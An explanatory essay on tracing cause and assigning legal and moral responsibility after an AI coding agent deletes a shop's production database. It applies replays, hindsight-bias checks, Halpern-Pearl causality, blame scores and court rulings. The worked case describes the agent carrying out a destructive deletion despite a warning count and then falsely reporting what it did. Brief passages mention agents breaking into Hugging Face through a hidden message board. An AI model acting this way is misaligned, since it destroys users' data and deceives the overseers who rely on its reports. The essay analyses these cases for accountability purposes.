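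Frequent false alarms also do harm. If the only response to an alarm was to stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs in the two main groups. The shop's harness maker could fairly raise a similar objection to a rule that questioned every deletion, but the objection would be less convincing against a rule that questioned only deletions 200 times larger than the request.

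Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied robots in simulation, so their percentages do not apply to coding agents, but their definition of the last recoverable moment does. If the shop's host deletes data immediately and the shop has no backup, that moment is the engineer's approval at step 8. If the host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, it comes two days after step 9. In that case, an alert about a mass deletion would be useful even if it arrived an hour late.

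### Why nobody can replay the approval

An investigator can restore a model to step 7 as often as necessary, because each copy starts with no memory of the deletion. The engineer remembers it, so he would refuse if the investigator showed him the same prompt again, and the investigator would learn nothing about his choice that day.

The investigator can instead test the screen on other people. Suppose 40 engineers who don't know about the incident work through a series of ordinary approvals that includes this one. Half see "Delete test orders", and the other half see a version that also names the production database. If most of the first group approve and most of the second refuse, the wording probably mattered. The test would show how engineers in general respond to the screen, but not what this engineer would have done.

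Existing research suggests that many would approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how automation bias and anchoring weaken oversight of agents. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. Paying more attention may not be enough. In a controlled study reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks that could not have exposed them.

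When earlier steps are replayed, each continuation may also reach an approval prompt that someone has to answer. The investigator could approve every request, which shows what happens if the person provides no protection, or approve requests at the rate measured in the test with other engineers. This choice can change the result, so a report should state it beside the gain.

### How hindsight distorts the stop-point table

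Once people know how an event ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording that can bias news readers, lists "they should have known" as a typical sign of this hindsight bias. It also describes a subtler sign, in which a writer picks out the early warnings and leaves out how uncertain things were at the time. A stop-point table is vulnerable to this because investigators build it by starting from the harm and searching backwards for warnings.

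The count of 40,000 looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the deletion. To test how obvious it was beforehand, the shop could give reviewers the transcript up to step 7 without telling them the outcome, mixed with similar transcripts from runs that ended well. It would then count how many reviewers stopped the run and how many of the harmless runs they also stopped. Canale and Soulis tested their live supervisors in much the same way. AI investigators need the same precaution, because telling them at the start of a prompt that a run failed encourages them to find a mistake.

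Knowing the outcome can also make an investigator overlook how many similar warnings came to nothing. If the engineer had approved 300 prompts that month and every one was harmless, a quick reply to the next would be easier to understand, and the harness maker would have to explain why its harness prompted him so often. If he had seen only two, and one had named its database, he would have had more reason to notice that this one did not. To judge fairly OpenAI's decision not to stop its test run on 27 June, an investigator would likewise need to know what other alerts the responders handled that week and what had come of them.

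## From the decisive step to the responsible party

Suppose the replays confirm that a correct runbook would have saved the shop's orders. Step 3 is then the decisive step, but several other failures, involving different parties, also had to happen before the orders disappeared. To identify the responsible party, an investigator also has to ask who had a duty to prevent each failure.

### Why the but-for test implicates everyone

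Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission. In the shop's case, the loss depended on at least six acts or omissions.

| What happened | What would probably have happened otherwise | Party behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The runbook gave the wrong address | The agent would have connected to staging | The shop |
| One credential opened both databases | The command would have failed on production | The shop |
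| The agent carried on after counting 40,000 rows | It would have stopped or checked the server | The model developer; the harness maker |
| The prompt did not name the database | The engineer would have refused | The harness maker |
| The engineer approved | The harness would not have run the command | The engineer |
| The host deleted the data immediately | The shop could have reversed the deletion | The database host |

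The test therefore implicates everyone. Some of the answers are only probable, but civil courts can accept this because a claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not.

The test is more useful for ruling out causes. The agent's false report at step 10 came after the deletion, so an honest report would not have prevented it. The false report would matter only if the shop relied on it and let a backup expire.

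### When neither approval was necessary

The but-for test can also exclude people who plainly contributed. Suppose the harness sends the prompt to two engineers, either of whom may approve, and both do. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have let the command run, so under the test neither approval caused the loss.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that avoids this result. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains that the method starts with a list of variables and equations for how they depend on each other. For the shop, each variable equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

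`A = max(A₁, A₂)`

`L = min(R, C, N, A, D)`

A₁ and A₂ are the two engineers' approvals, and either one is enough for permission to run the command (A). The loss (L) requires the wrong runbook (R), the broad credential (C), the ignored count (N), the permission (A) and the immediate deletion (D). The vague prompt is part of the background.

An event is a cause of the loss if it meets three conditions:

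1. The event and the loss both happened.
2. In some permitted set of circumstances, the loss would have depended on the event.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

The second condition lets an investigator suppose that one engineer had refused. The other engineer's approval would then have decided the outcome, so it counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies with the engineers swapped, so both approvals count as causes.

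Much of the difficulty is deciding which circumstances to permit. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say only Suzy broke the bottle, and the definition gives the same result if the model records whose rock hit.

The same thing could happen at the shop if the harness ran the command as soon as one engineer approved it and the other engineer's approval arrived a second later. Only the first engineer would then have caused the deletion, although both made the same mistake. To establish this, an investigator would need the time of each approval and the time the command started.

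*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the second condition. An investigator may hold other facts fixed only at the values they actually had, so imagining that the second engineer refused is no longer allowed. If the two approvals count equally, the cause is now the pair, and each approval is only part of a cause. All versions of the definition treat but-for causes the same way, so the choice of version makes no difference in the original case with one engineer. Halpern does not think anyone can convincingly prove that one definition is right, and argues instead that a definition should be useful.

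### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this definition into a score:

`degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)`

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1.

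| Approval rule | What the engineers did | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer decides | He approves | 1 |
| Both must approve | Both approve | 1 |
| Either may approve | Both approve | 1/2 |
| Any one of three may approve | All three approve | 1/3 |

These scores are not shares of the loss, because they can add up to more than 1. In the original case, each of the six items in the first table scores 1. A company could also lower each approver's score by adding more approvers, even if all were equally careless. Halpern calls the definition "naive" and considers alternatives, such as giving some variables more weight.

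The formula also does not account for duty. An employee whose job was to maintain the runbook gets the same score as a colleague who happened to open it and could have corrected it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternative actions open to each person, though they consider both necessary for moral judgements.

They account for what a person knew with a second measure, the degree of blame. This is the person's expected degree of responsibility, given how likely the person thought each possible situation was before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle contains live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

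Suppose the shop's engineer reasonably saw a 2% chance that the command would run on production. His degree of blame would be:

`0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02`

If the screen had shown the count of 40,000, a careful engineer might have put the chance at 60%, and the actual engineer's degree of blame would rise to 0.60. Halpern notes that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know. An investigator who instead used what the engineer knew after the loss would be showing hindsight bias, because the probability would then be 1 and the engineer's blame would equal his full responsibility.

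### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Courts add the missing element of duty. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the page it linked to ruled out requests after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

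Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

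Much of the case depended on which records each side produced. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

German courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misstatements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a June ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though Google argued users could check them. The shop could cite these cases if the harness maker argued that the production address was one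 click away. But those rulings protected members of the public who relied on a company's information, whereas the engineer was a professional whose approval was supposed to be a check.

These cases also concerned what software told people. The ruling most relevant to agents came on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a shopping agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a US federal appeals court held that an AI agent is a "tool, not a person" under the federal hacking statute. This means the agent cannot be the intruder under that statute, but it does not establish which of the people behind a tool was careless.

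### Four kinds of claim

**Negligence** requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and damage that the failure caused. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites a law firm's warning that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards settle. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Hawthorne, however, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A victim could go uncompensated if everyone had been careful.

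**A principal's responsibility** covers what others do on the principal's behalf. Courts are unlikely to treat an AI agent as an independent legal actor, so they will probably ask what the company or person using it had authorised. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business permitted its chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business led customers to believe it could do. In the Davos case, where an agent agreed to a sponsorship overnight, the organisers could argue that the agent had apparent authority because the user let it negotiate in his name. Apparent authority would not help the shop, because nobody relied on a promise from its agent.

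The supplier can also act on someone else's behalf. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case in which a court let claims against Workday, a maker of HR software, proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The case shows that a supplier may have to answer directly to people it never dealt with, although the court did not find Workday liable.

**Contract terms** often determine what a business can recover from its suppliers. Astris Law's *AI agent liability* says a supplier's terms bind the business that accepts them and usually shift the risk onto it, but don't bind its customers or a regulator. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that older technology contracts can rule out any meaningful recovery and may not give the customer a right to logs. For example, if an enforceable term capped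 the harness maker's liability at a year's fees and the shop paid $100 a month, the shop could recover at most $1,200 from the harness maker, however clear the evidence.

**Product liability** covers defects such as an unsafe design, missing safeguards or inadequate warnings. Only individuals can claim under the EU's new directive, so the shop cannot use it. In the United States, courts often refuse product liability claims between businesses when the loss is purely financial, so the shop would probably have to rely on its contract there too.

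### Applying the tests to the shop's case

The shop's customers would most likely claim against the shop, which took their orders and chose to use the agent. The shop could not avoid those claims by blaming the agent or pointing to its suppliers' terms. It could then try to recover its losses from the other companies, which would reply that the shop had contributed to the loss.

| Claim | Record that would support it | Record that would defeat it |
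|---|---|---|
| The shop neglected its runbook | A message telling the maintainer about the new addresses months earlier | An edit history showing that an intruder had changed the address |
| The shop issued too broad a credential | The host's offer of a staging-only credential, which the shop ignored | Evidence that the host offered no narrower credential |
| The harness maker hid the command's target | The saved screen, with only "Delete test orders" on it | A saved screen that displayed the production address |
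| The harness maker set no limit on deletions | The policy version, with no rule about the number of rows | A settings log showing that the shop had turned such a rule off |
| The model developer released a model that ignores warnings | The exact input to the model after step 7, including the count | An input from which the harness had cut the count |
| The engineer approved carelessly | A screen log showing that he saw the count or the address | A screen log showing that he saw neither |
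| The host should have kept a recoverable copy | A contract or guide promising one | A log showing that the shop had declined the protection |

The shop's own fault is probably the easiest to prove, because it controlled both the runbook and the credential. If the maintainer was careless, the shop would normally be liable for that as the employer.

The harness maker is the most promising target for a claim, because it chose the words on the screen and could foresee that users would rely on them. The missing deletion limit is a weaker ground unless competing products had such a limit or earlier customers had reported similar losses.

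A claim against the model developer would be harder. In the invented replays, the unchanged agent deleted the orders in 16 of 20 runs, so its mistake was not rare. The developer could also have known about the general risk. Shapira and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their agents could carry out tasks on their own but did not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. But the shop may have no contract with the developer, and the developer can argue that harness makers should add limits to guard against this risk.

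The engineer was a but-for cause of the loss, but the case against him is weak if he saw only three words. His employer would normally pay for the harm his carelessness caused, so the main risk to him is losing his job. The claim against the host depends mostly on what the host promised, because a valid credential gave it little reason to suspect a mistake.

A court dividing the loss under comparative negligence would weigh the parties' conduct instead of using the scores above. Suppose it assigned 40% of a $100,000 loss to the harness maker and 60% to the shop. The shop would recover $40,000 in some American states, but nothing in the many states that bar claimants who were mostly at fault.

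### Whether autonomy leaves a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that their makers and operators cannot predict or control what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to hold these people responsible, and nobody else can be held responsible instead. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) finds a similar gap in the law when an agent breaks into a company without anyone telling it to.

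Others believe that someone is always responsible for an agent's mistakes. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* says flatly that the business that deployed the agent is liable. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, has refused to treat agents as independent actors.

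*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* bases its similar view on a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. For example, the harness did not have to run the model's command, and the shop did not have to use the harness. The paper makes an exception for negligence, which may shift the balance of blame. Without that exception, the harness maker could write a misleading prompt and blame whoever accepted it.

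The two sides are partly answering different questions. Matthias asks who deserves blame, while a rule that the deployer pays can compensate a victim without blaming anyone. The shop's case leaves little gap in either blame or compensation, because every failure in the first table traces back to something a person or company could have done differently.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Matthias's argument better, because nobody at OpenAI designed the agents' message board or told them to break in. But security staff had recognised the board in June, two weeks before the attack. A developer has a much weaker claim that it could not have predicted an agent's behaviour if its own records contain a warning. A responsibility gap is therefore most plausible for the first incident of its kind, and should shrink as developers publish more cases.

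### Computing each party's share

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to calculate responsibility from detailed records of a run. They begin with each party's causal contribution:

`κ(p) = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm with party p's decisions neutralised)`

A party's share is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot escape responsibility by staying ignorant. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap.

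Suppose the shop's orders are lost in 80% of unchanged replays. A correct runbook and a narrower credential would reduce this to zero, as would a recoverable copy at the host, and a clearer prompt would reduce it to 30%. If institutions bear nothing, the shares of these three parties are:

| Party | κ | Share if all three could foresee the loss | Share if the host could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.80 | 38% | 62% |
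| Harness maker | 0.50 | 24% | 38% |
| Host | 0.80 | 38% | 0% |

One yes-or-no judgement about the host moves more than a third of the responsibility onto the others. The formulas also set the ratio between the parties but define the institutional share as whatever is left, so someone still has to decide how large that share should be.

Hu and colleagues then divide each party's responsibility among several dimensions, such as regulation, professional standards and everyday practice. This produces a table of scores, which they call a responsibility tensor, with one entry for each combination of party, harm and dimension. They use weights to combine the dimensions into a single share. Communities with different values would choose different weights, which Hu and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes the disagreement visible.

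Their worked example, a web-browsing agent, does not assign numerical shares of responsibility. Their monitor flags a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through a run, and they attribute the mistake to the tool's developer because the developer did not specify where the tool should search. The monitor estimates only the risk of failure, so the link to the developer is the researchers' own judgement. In their tests, such monitors predicted failures from partial runs well above chance. These predictions are useful for stopping an agent but do not establish who was at fault.

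Under the proposal, people must still decide questions of foreseeability, authority and obligation before deployment, and this is its most practical part. The shop and the harness maker could agree in their contract who must maintain addresses, limit credentials and name the target of a deletion. An investigator could then compare the record with those duties without the tensor.

### Blame falling on the nearest human

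The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that people who operate automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if that person had little control. The shop's engineer is an obvious candidate for this blame because his name is next to the approval.

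Recent experiments give her warning mixed support. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited almost 700 people in Britain and the United States for five studies. Participants read short stories in which an AI system, and in most cases a person's request, led to bank accounts being hacked. They then rated each party from 0 to 100.

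| Story | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the AI more when it had chosen the harmful method, and the user more when the user had specified it. In a version with the roles swapped, an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack accounts. People rated that person above 90 for both causality and blame, so they seem to judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice.

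None of the stories included an approval screen, so the studies do not directly test the engineer's position. His case looks like the second story, in which a person sets a harmless goal and the AI chooses the means. But a log entry recording that he "approved deletion on production" makes his case look like the first, in which the user specifies the harmful act. The wording of the entry could affect how harshly people judge him.

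The ratings also depended on which other parties the story included. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the user as less responsible, even though the user in this version also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's average score for causality fell from 51 to 25. These comparisons used separately recruited groups, and participants judged fiction with no money at stake, so the exact figures may not apply to a jury. The results still suggest that leaving the developer out of an account makes the user look worse.

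### How unequal logging shifts blame

The same bias can enter a formal analysis. Halpern explains that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a person's cancer. The equations for the shop had this weakness because they treated the vague prompt as background. An analyst could use them to identify the engineers' approvals as causes, but not the harness maker's wording.

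A missing log entry can have the same effect. Suppose two engineers approve the deletion, but the second uses a phone app that saves no record. The model then contains only the first approval, so the first engineer's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1 and the second's falls to 0, even though neither engineer acted differently.

The people closest to the final action usually leave the most detailed records. The harness logs the engineer's approval to the second, but the decision to leave the database's name off the screen might be recorded only in the harness maker's design notes, which the shop may have no contractual right to see. A shared runbook without an edit history would not show who should have updated it.

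Courts can partly correct this. In *Moffatt*, the passenger had the best record, and Air Canada's failure to produce more evidence counted against it. But a court can draw that inference only against a party that should have produced the evidence, so it does not help an engineer whose manager reads only the approval log.

An investigator can reduce the bias by listing every party and control before reading the logs, and marking each item as recorded, missing or never logged. A missing entry should count as unknown, not as evidence that nothing happened. If a missing entry could change the result, the investigator can calculate the result both ways and report the range. For example, if nobody can tell whether the second engineer approved, the first engineer's degree of responsibility is between 1/2 and 1.
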